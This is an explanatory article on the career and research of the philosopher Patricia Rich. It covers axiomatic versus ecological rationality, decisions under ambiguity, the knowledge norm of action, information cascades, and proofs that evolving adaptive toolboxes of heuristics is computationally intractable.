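# Patricia Rich: career and work on rationality, decision-making and computational limits

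## Training, academic posts and the ideas behind the work

Patricia Rich is a philosopher at the University of Bayreuth in Germany who works on rational choice, how groups form beliefs, and the limits that computation places on thinking. Most of this work falls within the philosophy of economics. In 2024, though, Rich and five co-authors argued in a paper that building human-level AI is computationally intractable, meaning roughly that it would take more computing steps than anyone could ever carry out. The lead author, Iris van Rooij, is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The University of Bayreuth's list of Rich's publications, *Veröffentlichungen "Rich, Patricia"*, had 17 entries in mid-November 2026, four of them co-written with van Rooij.

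Economics and AI are more closely related than they appear. In *Comparing the axiomatic and ecological approaches to rationality*, Rich (2014) held that a theory of how people ought to choose and reason must be usable as a guide, and that rationality must therefore be "in some sense attainable". A method of choosing that needs more computation than a brain can perform seems not to meet that requirement. Computer scientists have a mathematical theory of which tasks require too much computation, and it applies to an evolutionary process or a team of engineers as much as to a person making a choice.

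### From Pittsburgh to Bayreuth

Rich received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in May 2015 with the dissertation *Rationality in Context: Practical Guidance Through a Hybrid Approach*. The university's *Ph.D. Alumni* page lists advisors for most graduates of those years but none for Rich. On the University of Bayreuth page *Prof. Dr. Patricia Rich*, Rich describes the dissertation as an attempt to examine and reconcile the most influential concepts of rationality in economics and psychology. *Axiomatic and ecological rationality*, a later article drawn from the dissertation, starts from the practical aim that research on rationality should help individuals improve. In *Helpful Rationality Assessments*, Rich (2017) illustrates the approach with the example of a friend whose claims about current affairs often seem far-fetched, and adds that the same method applies to choices, probability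 estimates and arguments.

Rich's first post after the doctorate was at the University of Bristol, in 2015-16. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher there, held a European Research Council grant from January 2013 to January 2017, according to the University of Bristol's *ERC Starting Grant*. Rich was one of two researchers who replaced two departed members of the project, as Pettigrew's interviewer noted in Imperfect Cognitions' *Epistemic Utility Theory*.

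Epistemic utility theory uses the tools for judging actions to judge beliefs. According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, it treats possible states of belief as options to choose between and measures how good each would be given the way the world turns out. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it will not. If each degree of confidence is penalised by the square of its distance from the truth, with a true claim counting as 1 and a false one as 0, the total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Someone who is 50 per cent confident in each claim is certain to get a lower penalty, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The first person is therefore certain to do worse than an available alternative, which is a reason to obey the laws of probability that doesn't depend on money or any other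 practical gain. Much depends on the scoring rule, however, and according to the project description, existing arguments often rested on strong assumptions.

From 2017 to 2019 Rich worked in the "Knowledge and Decision" group at the University of Hamburg. Moritz Schulz led the group with about €1 million from the German Research Foundation (DFG), awarded under its Emmy Noether programme for young group leaders. Universität Hamburg's *New Emmy Noether Group in the Institute of Philosophy* (2016) announced places for four young researchers. The group started from knowledge-first epistemology, which treats knowledge as basic instead of explaining it as belief plus further ingredients. Standard decision theory uses degrees of belief and has no place for knowledge. DFG's *Knowledge and Decision* calls this odd, since people seem to seek knowledge in good part because they want to decide well.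 The puzzle of what knowledge adds goes back to Plato's *Meno*, in which a traveller with a merely true opinion about the road arrives just as surely as one who knows the way. The DFG credits two of the project's papers to Rich alone, one on the logic of probabilistic knowledge (2020) and one on the knowledge norm of action (2021). According to that norm, one may rely on a claim in deciding what to do only if one knows it.

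Rich has been Junior Professor of Philosophy of Economics at Bayreuth since the winter semester of 2019-20. In September 2026 the University of Bayreuth's page on Rich still listed the position as "Professor (fixed term)". It also listed Rich's research topics as strategic behaviour where people learn from one another, decisions under ambiguity (when the chances are not known well enough to give each outcome a single probability), and which kinds of thinking could have evolved, given how much computation they need.

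### Two early papers in game theory

Before her work on computation, Rich published on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the others do.

In *Rethinking common belief, revision, and backward induction*, Rich (2015) took up a long dispute about the centipede game. Two players alternate for a fixed number of turns. On each turn, a player can either end the game and take the larger share of a pot, or pass, which makes the pot grow and gives the other player the same choice. On the last turn, taking pays more than passing, so a rational player takes. The player one turn earlier can predict this and does better by taking first. Repeating this argument back to the first turn, a method called backward induction, implies that the first player ends the game immediately, although both would have earned more by passing for a while.

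The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that common belief in rationality, where the players are rational, believe each other to be rational, believe that the others believe it, and so on, does not guarantee the backward induction outcome. If the first player passes, the second is surprised and must revise some belief. The second player may then expect more passing and pass too, so a first player who foresees this has a good reason to pass. Stalnaker relied on the AGM postulates, a standard set of rules for revising beliefs in light of new information. Rich replied that these rules, together with the structure of common belief, justify a further restriction on how the players may revise their beliefs. Rich proved that, under this restriction, common belief in rationality at the start of the game guarantees the backward induction outcome. The theorem covers every finite game, with any number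 of players, in which all earlier moves are visible and backward induction gives a single solution. A defender of Stalnaker can accept the proof and still reject the restriction, so the disagreement is now about whether the restriction is justified.

In the other paper, *Honesty through repeated interactions* (2016), Rich and Zollman asked what keeps animals' signals honest when lying would benefit the sender. The usual answer in biology had been the handicap principle, which holds that honest signals must harm the sender enough that only animals in real need will send them. Yet field researchers have found little evidence that begging does young birds much harm.

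Rich and Zollman set out their alternative in a chick-and-parent game. The chick is either needy or healthy, and it loses *c* if it begs. A needy chick loses *a* if it goes unfed, a healthy one loses the smaller amount *b*, and a parent who gives up the food loses *d*. Because the two are related, each also counts a fraction *r* of the other's gains and losses. A healthy chick that begs and is fed gains *b*, less *c* for begging and *rd* for the harm to its parent, so it has a motive to lie whenever *c* is less than *b* − *rd*. With *b* = 0.4, *d* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, *c* would have to be at least 0.25 to keep the chick honest.

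When the game is repeated, the parent can keep track of how often the chick begs, though it never learns whether the chick was really hungry. It stops responding to a chick that begs more often than chicks are hungry. If chicks are hungry 30 per cent of the time, a chick can beg only that often without being ignored, so it does best to beg when it is hungry and food is worth most to it. Honesty is then stable even if begging itself does the chick almost no harm. The model has other stable outcomes, including some in which the chick begs less often than it is hungry, so the result shows that reputation *could* keep signals honest. Rich and Zollman proposed several experiments to test whether it does so in real nests.

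### Expected utility, and what it leaves out

The concept of rationality that dominates economics is the maximising of expected utility: take the value of each possible outcome of an option, weight it by its probability, and add up. In symbols, an option with outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, has the value

V = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

where *u* measures how much the person values each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 with a gamble on the same sums in which the loss has probability two-thirds. For someone who cares only about money, and values each euro equally, the first is worth €5 and the second nothing.

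The standard defence of choosing in this way is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It applies to anyone whose preferences meet three conditions. The preferences rank all the options without going round in circles. No option is infinitely better than another. If one option is at least as good as a second, it stays so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with some third option. For anyone who meets these conditions, there are numbers *u* such that the person always prefers the option with the higher V. The conditions require a person's wants to fit together, but they don't settle what to want. Rationality in this sense is called axiomatic rationality because it means consistency with a set of axioms.

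The theorem does not account for the effort of working out what to choose. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, noted in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Similarly, backward induction is as well defined in chess as in the centipede game, but nobody can carry it out from the opening position.

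In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-calculating "economic man" with an agent that has only the information and computing power of real organisms. His idea is known as bounded rationality, a term that now covers a wide range of theories, some about how people choose and others about how they should.

Many of these theories are built around heuristics, simple procedures for judging or choosing that need not be exact or optimal. A well-known example is "take the best". Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger first asks whether one of them is the national capital. If so, they pick that city. If not, they go on to the next most reliable clue, perhaps whether one has a team in the top football league. They stop at the first clue that separates the two cities and never weigh the clues against each other.

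On one influential view, such a shortcut is rational if it works well where people use it. In *New Philosophical Underpinnings for Ecological Rationality*, Rich defines ecological rationality as the degree to which a way of thinking can be expected to perform well in its environment. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin developed the idea from Simon's work and judge a heuristic by its accuracy, speed and how little information it needs. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, Gigerenzer (2019) points out that Savage confined the axioms to "small worlds", in which one knows every possible future state and its consequences. Outside small worlds, consistency may be a poor guide to success. A main subject of Rich's early work was how far consistency and success really conflict as standards of rationality.

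However, a fast heuristic must first be found and matched to the right situations, which could itself be a very hard problem. In their first joint paper, Rich and van Rooij's group ask whether evolution could have solved it.

### When a problem is too hard to compute

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. For an input of *n* items, one method might need *n*² steps and another 2ⁿ.

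| Items (*n*) | *n*² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps, at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware hardly helps with the second method. Each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a constant multiple of a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is intractable if no algorithm does this for all inputs. An intractable problem can still have plenty of easy cases, and small ones are usually manageable.

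Proving directly that no fast algorithm exists for a problem is extremely difficult, so researchers use reductions to compare problems instead. A reduction is a quick way of translating every case of problem A into a case of problem B with the same answer. For example, problem A might ask whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and problem B whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. The reduction keeps the list and sets the target at half the total. For 3, 5, 8 and 10, the total is 26 and the target is 13. Since 3 + 10 = 13, the list can be split. Any fast method for B would therefore also give a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a new problem is hard, researchers translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one, not the other way round.

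Both questions belong to NP, the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, however long finding one takes. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give fast algorithms for thousands of others, in scheduling, logic, route planning and elsewhere, for which nobody has found one despite decades of trying.

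That is strong evidence, but not a proof. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and whether P equals NP is the most famous open question in the field. Computer scientists formulated it in the early 1970s, and it was still open in early December 2026. A proof that a problem is NP-hard holds whatever the answer, but concluding that the problem is intractable requires P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, and the intractability results in Rich's joint work are conditional on it.

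## Rational choice, ambiguity and beliefs in groups

### Consistency and success

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. These circular preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory. Defenders of the axioms often warn that a trader could exploit such a person with a scheme philosophers call a money pump. Starting with juice, the person would pay a few cents to swap it for coffee, a few more to swap the coffee for tea, and a few more to get the juice back. The trader could repeat this until the person ran out of money. Supporters of ecological rationality answer that hardly anyone meets such a trader. In their view, an inconsistency matters only if it does harm in the circumstances in which people actually choose.

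In *Comparing the axiomatic and ecological approaches to rationality*, Rich argued that the two sides disagree much less than they think, partly because the axiomatic side assesses the outcome of a choice while the ecological side assesses the procedure behind it. To compare the two approaches in one language, Rich adapted a framework called SCOP ("state context property"). The physicist Diederik Aerts had developed it with quantum mechanics in mind, where measuring an object changes it. A SCOP model therefore allows a thing and its surroundings to change each other.

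In Rich's version, the model represents a human mind. It lists the states the mind can be in, the contexts it can meet, and the properties it can have, such as holding a belief or having a goal. One function gives each state's properties. Another gives the probability that one pair of state and context will lead to another. For example, one pair is a mind facing a quiz question about which of two cities is larger, and another is a mind that has settled on an answer, with the answer now on paper.

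Both standards of rationality then become ways of scoring what happens between such pairs. An axiomatic theory consists of axioms, the contexts they apply to, and a rule that scores a move 1 if it breaks no axiom and 0 otherwise. A procedure's expected score is its probability of obeying the axioms. Ecological rationality compares procedures by accuracy, speed and efficiency, where accuracy means the expected value of the result for the task. If one procedure is at least as good as another in all three respects, it is at least as rational.

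From these definitions Rich proved two "fundamental agreement theorems", which apply to an axiomatic theory in the contexts it is meant for. According to the first, if two procedures are equally fast and efficient, the one more likely to obey the axioms is more ecologically rational. According to the second, if two procedures are both certain to obey the axioms but one is faster and more efficient, that one is more ecologically rational, even though the axiomatic standard cannot distinguish between them.

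The proofs take only a few lines because most of the result follows directly from the main assumption. Rich takes the value of the task from the axiomatic theory itself, so that a result is worth 1 if it satisfies the axioms and 0 if it doesn't. A procedure's accuracy is then, by definition, the rate at which it is expected to satisfy the axioms, so one that satisfies them 90 per cent of the time has an accuracy of 0.9. Rich considers it a weak assumption that whatever the axioms are designed to achieve is valuable.

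A supporter of ecological rationality can reject this. In a quiz about cities, the aim is to answer correctly, and someone can be perfectly consistent and wrong every time. If answers are scored by whether they are right, the theorems no longer apply. Gigerenzer's point that the axioms belong in small worlds is a reason to expect such cases to be common. The theorems do establish that the two standards agree once both sides accept the same aim. This is close to Rich's conclusion that most of the disagreement should disappear when people are precise about the context, the problem and the values in question.

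Rich sides with ecological rationality on the remaining differences. Someone who stakes their savings on a lottery ticket and wins gets a good outcome from a bad procedure, and we wouldn't call the choice rational. We also consider some choices more rational than others, whereas an axiomatic theory only sorts them into rational and irrational.

Each standard has drawbacks. General rules work across many situations but may suit a particular one badly, while finding a procedure that fits the details takes time and effort. Ecological rationality also leaves open how much accuracy a gain in speed is worth, and whether to judge a shortcut for guessing city sizes by how it does on German cities, on all cities, or on quiz questions in general. In *Axiomatic and ecological rationality*, Rich concluded that both approaches are workable and that each can adopt important insights from the other. In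 a conference abstract, Rich suggested one such insight, that psychologists who study one heuristic at a time could treat rationality as a feature of a whole person and a whole life, as philosophers from Aristotle to Robert Nozick did.

### Choosing without exact probabilities

Expected utility theory requires a probability for every outcome, and people often don't have one. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the problem in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins. If they were maximising expected utility, they would have to think red and black were each less than 50 per cent likely in the unknown urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

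The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for such situations in 1951. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, it values an option at a weighted average of its best and worst cases. If α is the weight on the worst case,

value = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

If an act pays 0 at worst and 100 at best, someone with α = 0.7 values it at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30, and so prefers a sure 40. Someone with α = 0.5 values it at 50 and chooses the act. Someone with α = 0.6 values the two options equally.

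With the economists Simon Grant and Jack Stecher, Rich developed a more general theory of people who choose by the best and worst cases. In *The key to the knowledge norm of action is ambiguity*, Rich (2021) recommends to philosophers a version with four axioms. The first three are that the person can rank all the options in a consistent order, that an option that pays more whatever happens is better, and that small changes in an option do not make its value jump. The fourth axiom, which is new, is that the person must not prefer one ambiguous option to another that has both a better worst case and a better best case. For instance, an option worth between €5 and €100 ranks at least as high as one worth between €4 and €95.

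Grant, Rich and Stecher proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some function of the worst and best expected utilities represents those preferences. Hurwicz's rule, which gives the worst case a fixed weight, is one such function, but others let the weight vary. A fixed weight can seem odd when the stakes change. For example, someone who looks only at the worst case would take a sure million dollars over an option worth at least slightly less than a million and possibly ten trillion. The theorem also covers a rule, defended by the economist Ken Binmore, under which people become less cautious as the worst case improves.

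This version still assumes that people maximise expected utility when they know the probabilities. Grant, Rich and Stecher removed that assumption in *Bayes and Hurwicz without Bernoulli* (2022). They use the best and worst cases of each ambiguous option to convert it into an equivalent lottery with known odds. The person may then value lotteries in a systematic way other than expected utility, for example by giving extra weight to certainty. Economists can therefore combine a theory of known risks with a separate theory of ambiguity.

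### Elvis and the umbrella

Rich used the theory to defend the knowledge norm of action, under which people may act only on what they know. One objection is that people must act while uncertain. Rich's reply begins with the philosopher Sarah Moss's idea that people can know probabilities, such as that rain is between 70 and 80 per cent likely. But this idea does not answer a counterexample that the philosophers Mueller and Ross published in 2017.

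Elvis is worried about his blue suede shoes. Buying an umbrella costs him 20 units of utility. If he doesn't buy one, he loses 50.01 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Buying is better if the probability of rain is above 20/50.01, or about 0.39992. Elvis puts it at 0.4, which is also the probability that his evidence supports. Mueller and Ross's argument then runs as follows:

1. Elvis doesn't know that the probability of rain is at least 0.39992.
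2. Elvis should do whatever maximises expected utility at a probability of 0.4, which is to buy the umbrella.
3. So Elvis acts rightly in buying the umbrella, although he isn't acting on knowledge.

The first premise is supported by the idea that knowledge must not be a matter of luck. No one can read evidence so finely, so Elvis would still have said 0.4 if the evidence had supported 0.39, as it easily could have. The second premise is standard decision theory, and most earlier defenders of the norm accepted it and argued against the first.

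Rich replies that no version of the story makes both premises convincing. If Elvis has just read a reliable forecast of exactly 40 per cent, it is hard to see why he doesn't know the probability, so the first premise fails. If he has only looked at a grey sky and half remembers an old forecast, the first premise is true, but he may know at most that the probability lies between 0.35 and 0.45. Expected utility theory cannot use a range, so the second premise loses its support. Elvis might still settle on exactly 0.4, but Rich holds that this belief would be faulty, as would an action based on it, because he could have acted on the weaker claim that he does know.

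Mueller and Ross had considered giving Elvis a range of probabilities. They assumed that he might then either buy or not buy, because each choice is best somewhere in the range. On that rule he could buy the umbrella, sell it back for slightly less, and repeat this until he was broke. The theory of ambiguity avoids this money pump because it gives Elvis a complete and consistent ranking. With a range of 0.35 to 0.45, doing nothing has an expected loss between 17.50 and 22.50. If Elvis puts a weight of 0.7 on the worst case, he values doing nothing at a loss of 21 and buys the umbrella for 20. If the weight is 0.3, he values it at a loss of 19 and keeps his money.

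The reply removes a conflict between the norm and decision theory but, as Rich says, it is most persuasive to people who already like the norm. Rich suggests that they treat the conflict as a reason to give up expected utility theory in such cases. Someone who thinks that rational people always have exact degrees of belief will draw the opposite conclusion. A critic could also argue that the difficulty returns at the ends of the range. With equal weights on the best and worst cases, a range of 0.35 to 0.45 just favours buying, while a range of 0.345 to 0.445 favours doing nothing, and Elvis can hardly tell which range reflects what he knows.

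Other objections to the norm are unaffected by ambiguity. Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, argues that scientists may properly act on some claims without knowing them. For example, an engineer designing a bridge relies on Newton's mechanics, which is strictly false and so cannot be known. A defender might answer that the engineer instead acts on the knowledge that Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for bridges.

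### Could ambiguous beliefs survive evolution?

Many philosophers and economists think that rational people would not have ambiguous beliefs. In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) instead asked the ecological question of whether people with such beliefs do worse.

They ran simulations on a 20 × 20 grid, with agents in half of the cells. Each cell had a randomly generated decision problem, with payoffs from 0 to 100, and a set of probability distributions representing what an agent there could believe. Expected utility maximisers drew one distribution from the set at random and acted on it. "Maxmin" agents used the whole set and chose the action with the best worst-case expected payoff. Regret minimisers also used the whole set, but chose the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best alternative. Other agents chose at random, and the games also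 included altruists, who counted the other player's payoff as their own.

After every 50 rounds, new agents replaced the worst-performing 10 per cent. The more a type had earned in total, the more likely a new agent was to belong to it. Galeazzi and Rich ran each setting 100 times, for up to 500 generations.

| Environment | Most successful with 3 actions | Most successful with 7 actions |
|---|---|---|
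| Individual decisions | Regret minimisers | Expected utility maximisers |
| Games of all kinds | No clear winner | Expected utility maximisers |
| Coordination games | Maxmin | Maxmin or regret minimisers |

Ambiguous beliefs did best in coordination games, where a player does best by matching the other player's action. In these games, one of the two ambiguous types always took over the population quickly.

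The stag hunt shows how this can happen. Two hunters each get 3 if both go for the stag, a hunter who goes for it alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts hares gets 2. Maxmin agents and regret minimisers who know nothing about the other hunter choose hares. An expected utility maximiser goes for the stag if the other hunter seems more than two-thirds likely to do so. If beliefs are drawn evenly at random, one maximiser in three goes for the stag. If the three types are equally common, only one agent in nine hunts stags, and those who do earn a third of a point on average instead of 2. Maxmin agents and regret minimisers do better here because they behave alike, although everyone would be better off if all hunted stags.

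Galeazzi and Rich tested whether the ambiguous types won only because they all had the same set of beliefs, while each maximiser had a different one. Shifting each ambiguous agent's set by about five percentage points made little difference. Giving all the maximisers in a game the same belief helped them only a little, and they still rarely survived. They often coordinated, but on a poor outcome. For example, two people who must meet at either the bar or the bathroom will go to the bathroom if each thinks the other is likely to be there. If they have no firm expectation, they are more likely to compare the payoffs and choose the bar.

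The result depends on the simulation's assumption that expected utility maximisers act on an arbitrary belief from the set and never learn from what other agents do. A maximiser who noticed that everyone goes to the bar would soon expect to meet people there. Galeazzi and Rich mention letting beliefs narrow with experience as a possible extension.

### Following the crowd

People who do learn from each other face a different problem. Suppose diners arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants, one of which is better. Each has a private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time and can see where earlier diners went, but not what tips they had. The first diner follows their own tip. The second does too, using it to break the tie if it conflicts with the first diner's choice. If both choose the same restaurant, the third should join them even with a tip for the other one, because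 two tips outweigh one. The third diner's choice therefore reveals nothing about their tip, so the fourth and everyone after should also join them, whatever their own tips.

Economists described such information cascades in two 1992 papers. In this version, the first two diners are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If they split, the process in effect starts again. The crowd ends up in the worse restaurant with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a diner choosing alone. But if 101 diners pooled their tips and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. Cascades are also fragile, because a long queue contains no more evidence than its first few members had. A single trustworthy review can send everyone to the other restaurant.

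Rich (2022), in *The Hidden Cost of Epistemic Conformity*, used simulations of information cascades to study the drawbacks of conformity. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, returned to cascades to examine a common claim in social epistemology, the study of how people form beliefs together, that rational individuals can make up an irrational group and irrational individuals a rational one. They are sceptical about real-life explanations that appeal to irrational individuals making up a rational group.

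In the restaurant example, a diner has a tip for the empty restaurant but sees two people in the other one. Joining them gives the diner a 70 per cent chance of eating well, while following the tip gives only a 30 per cent chance. Following the tip looks irrational, but it gives later diners information they would otherwise lack. Rich and Liu propose treating cascades as a case of epistemic cooperation. Researchers have long studied why people cooperate to their own disadvantage, and many of their explanations do not require anyone to be irrational.

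The University of Bayreuth lists two more papers by Rich on how beliefs spread. In a 2024 paper, Rich and Emmanuel Genot used an agent-based model to study what people share online when they expect one another to be rational. Rich's 2025 paper with Sergiu Spatan is about how strong ties, such as those between family members and close friends, can help people avoid bad beliefs but also keep them attached to such beliefs.

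## Whether evolution could have produced good rules of thumb

Heuristics such as "take the best" need very little computation, so someone with the right heuristic for every occasion could choose well without an extraordinary brain. Supporters of ecological rationality think evolution, culture and learning have given people something like this. They call it an adaptive toolbox, a stock of heuristics with a rule for picking one to fit the situation. Rich has worked with van Rooij's group on how hard it would be to arrive at such a toolbox.

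### From demons to a joint paper

Critics of classical theories of rationality have long complained that only a demon with unlimited computing power could follow them. In 2008, Gigerenzer and two co-authors restated this complaint in terms of complexity theory, arguing that a model of thinking must be tractable in the real world, which rules out NP-hard models. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018), Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues made the same complaint about the toolbox theory. They accepted that heuristics are easy to use, but proved that fitting a whole toolbox to an environment is NP-hard. In Radboud University's announcement, *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017), van Rooij said that the "heuristicists" had lost their lead over theorists who favour logic or probability, and that it was still an open question which theory of rationality was best.

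The group had already simulated the process in *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?* (Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues, 2015). They let populations of 500 toolboxes mutate, recombine and reproduce in environments where a perfect toolbox was always possible, and ran 20 simulations in each of three settings. In the most favourable setting, 80 per cent of the populations survived, but their members chose correctly only about 4 per cent of the time on average. No toolbox in any setting came close to being right 50 per cent of the time. However, selection was weak. A toolbox that was never right still had a 65 per cent chance of surviving to reproduce, compared with 81 per cent for one that was right half the time. The 2018 result is a theorem and doesn't depend on such simulation parameters, which is one reason it is more convincing.

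Rich and Ronald de Haan, of the University of Amsterdam, then joined the 2018 paper's five authors to write *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*. It appeared online on 30 October 2019, as Rich was changing jobs, and lists Rich at both Hamburg and Bayreuth. The group's interest in how toolboxes could arise overlapped with Rich's work on ecological rationality as a standard, and the joint paper cites three of Rich's articles on that standard.

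The new paper also explains why the result matters to philosophers who are naturalists about rationality. They hold that advice on how to think must rest on facts about what people can do. Ecological rationality seemed ideal for them, because people can use simple heuristics and often do well with them. But if no feasible process leads to a good set of heuristics, it is much less clear that people can be rational in this way in general.

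### What a toolbox has to do

To prove anything about toolboxes, Rich and colleagues first had to define them. Their definition starts with the environment, which has four parts:

- **Events** are facts that may or may not hold, such as "this player is famous" or "this stranger is smiling".
- **Situations** are the circumstances a person can meet. Each one settles which events hold.
- **Actions** are the possible responses, including conclusions such as "she will win".
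- **Satisfactory actions** are the responses that are good enough in a given situation. There may be several.

A heuristic is a "fast-and-frugal tree", a list of cues to check in order, each paired with an action. A person goes down the list, stops at the first cue that holds, and takes the action paired with it. If no cue holds, they take a default action. Another tree, the selector, works the same way but leads to a heuristic instead of an action. The selector and the heuristics make up the toolbox.

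This covers most of the heuristics that psychologists have proposed. In *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, a master's thesis from van Rooij's group, Sweers (2015) examined ten heuristics from Gigerenzer's work and found that eight could be written as such trees. One exception is tallying, where a person counts the points for and against each option and so cannot stop early.

The ecological rationality of a toolbox is then the share of situations in which it leads to a satisfactory action:

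*er* = situations handled satisfactorily / all situations

Rich and colleagues illustrate this with four situations, two about whether to trust someone and two about who will win a tennis match. Their example toolbox succeeds in one situation of each kind, so *er* = (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A toolbox with this score might have a selector that checks whether there is a match to predict. If there is, the person bets on the famous player. Otherwise, they trust anyone who smiles. This works for a friendly neighbour and a star in good form, but not for a smiling con artist or an injured star.

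The problem of toolbox adaptation is to find a toolbox for a given environment that stays within set limits on the number and length of its heuristics and reaches a minimum value of *er*. Toolbox theorists have never named a minimum, and some may think it doesn't belong in their theory. Rich and colleagues reply that without one, a person who never did anything satisfactory would still count as rational.

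### Why the search is hard

The number of possible toolboxes grows extremely fast. Rich and colleagues calculated it for environments with ten possible actions:

| Events in the environment | Possible toolboxes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 20 | 5.0 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 50 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰³ |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹⁸ |

For comparison, the universe contains about 10⁸⁰ elementary particles. But a huge number of possibilities doesn't necessarily make a search hard. A hundred names can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, yet a computer can quickly put them in alphabetical order because it doesn't have to try every arrangement.

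To show that no such shortcut exists for toolboxes, Rich and colleagues used a reduction from a problem called Dominating Set. An example is deciding whether *k* fire stations are enough for every town in a region to have either a station or a direct road to a town with one. For five towns in a row, A to E, two stations are enough, at B and D. For road networks in general, the problem is NP-hard.

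In a simplified version of the translation, each town has a lamp, and the events are "lamp A is lit", "lamp B is lit" and so on. For each town, there is a situation in which its own lamp and those of its direct neighbours are lit, and the only satisfactory action is to ring a bell. There is also one situation in which every lamp is dark and the only satisfactory action is to wait. The task is to find a single heuristic with at most *k* cues that gets every situation right.

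With the five towns, a heuristic that works is to ring if lamp B is lit, ring if lamp D is lit, and otherwise wait. The fire stations should also go at B and D. In general, a successful heuristic with *k* cues exists exactly when *k* stations are enough. A fast method for finding toolboxes would therefore also be a fast method for placing fire stations.

This example requires a perfect score, but it can be adapted to lower scores by adding situations that no toolbox can handle. With six of these added, a score of 50 per cent still requires getting all six of the original situations right. The 2018 paper proved the general theorem that toolbox adaptation is NP-hard for any fixed minimum score above zero, and the 2019 paper proved it again more simply. The problem remains NP-hard with only two actions, only one heuristic, or heuristics that each consist of a single action.

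The second theorem shows that adaptation is just as intractable when a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist, so the difficulty does not come from endless searches in environments that lack one. If a method could quickly find a good toolbox whenever one existed, it could also be used to solve the original NP-hard problem. One could run it on any environment, stop it after its usual time, and check the result, which is easy because it only involves trying the toolbox in each situation and counting. If the toolbox passed, a good one would exist, and if it failed, none could, since the method would have found it. Research on ecological rationality mostly looks for environments in which a given heuristic works well, but the heuristic may still be very hard to find in such an environment.

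The third theorem deals with gradual change, which is how most people imagine evolution working. Suppose a good toolbox already exists and the environment changes by only one event, situation or action. Even if a good toolbox is still possible, finding one is intractable. If it were easy, one could start from an almost empty environment, build up any other environment piece by piece, and update the toolbox at each step. The number of steps would be manageable, so this method would easily solve a problem that is known to be hard.

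Rich and colleagues explain that a small change in the world can require completely reorganising the toolbox. A process that keeps only small improvements can get stuck with a toolbox that every small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists.

### Minds that are easy to run but hard to evolve

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) found in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that two other theories, like the toolbox theory, leave the hardest part to evolution. Massive modularity holds that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, such as one for detecting cheats, each of which uses only a little of the available information. According to resource-rationality, people make the best use of their limited computing power by balancing the quality of a decision against the computation needed to reach it. Finding that balance is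 itself a hard problem, but two of the theory's main proponents, Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths, suggest that evolution has already produced good ways of making most decisions.

To compare the theories, Rich and colleagues defined one general problem. It specifies the situations an organism can face, how it perceives them, how good each action would be, and what kind of mind is allowed. The task is to find a mind of that kind whose actions are good enough on average. They proved this task intractable for three kinds of mind, using reductions from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of deciding whether one can pick some groups of three from a list so that every item appears exactly once. From the groups {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, for example, one would pick the first and the last.

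| Kind of mind | How it chooses | Running it | Evolving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive toolbox | A simple heuristic suited to the situation | Tractable | Intractable |
| Massively modular | Many specialised modules | Tractable | Intractable |
| Resource-rational | Heuristics that balance quality against cost | Tractable | Intractable |
| Classical | Maximises expected utility | Intractable | Tractable |

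The classical mind is easy to evolve because it follows a short procedure. It goes through every combination of actions and possible circumstances and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The procedure is the same length however complicated the world is, so it would only have to evolve once. The organism has to do all the hard work of carrying it out.

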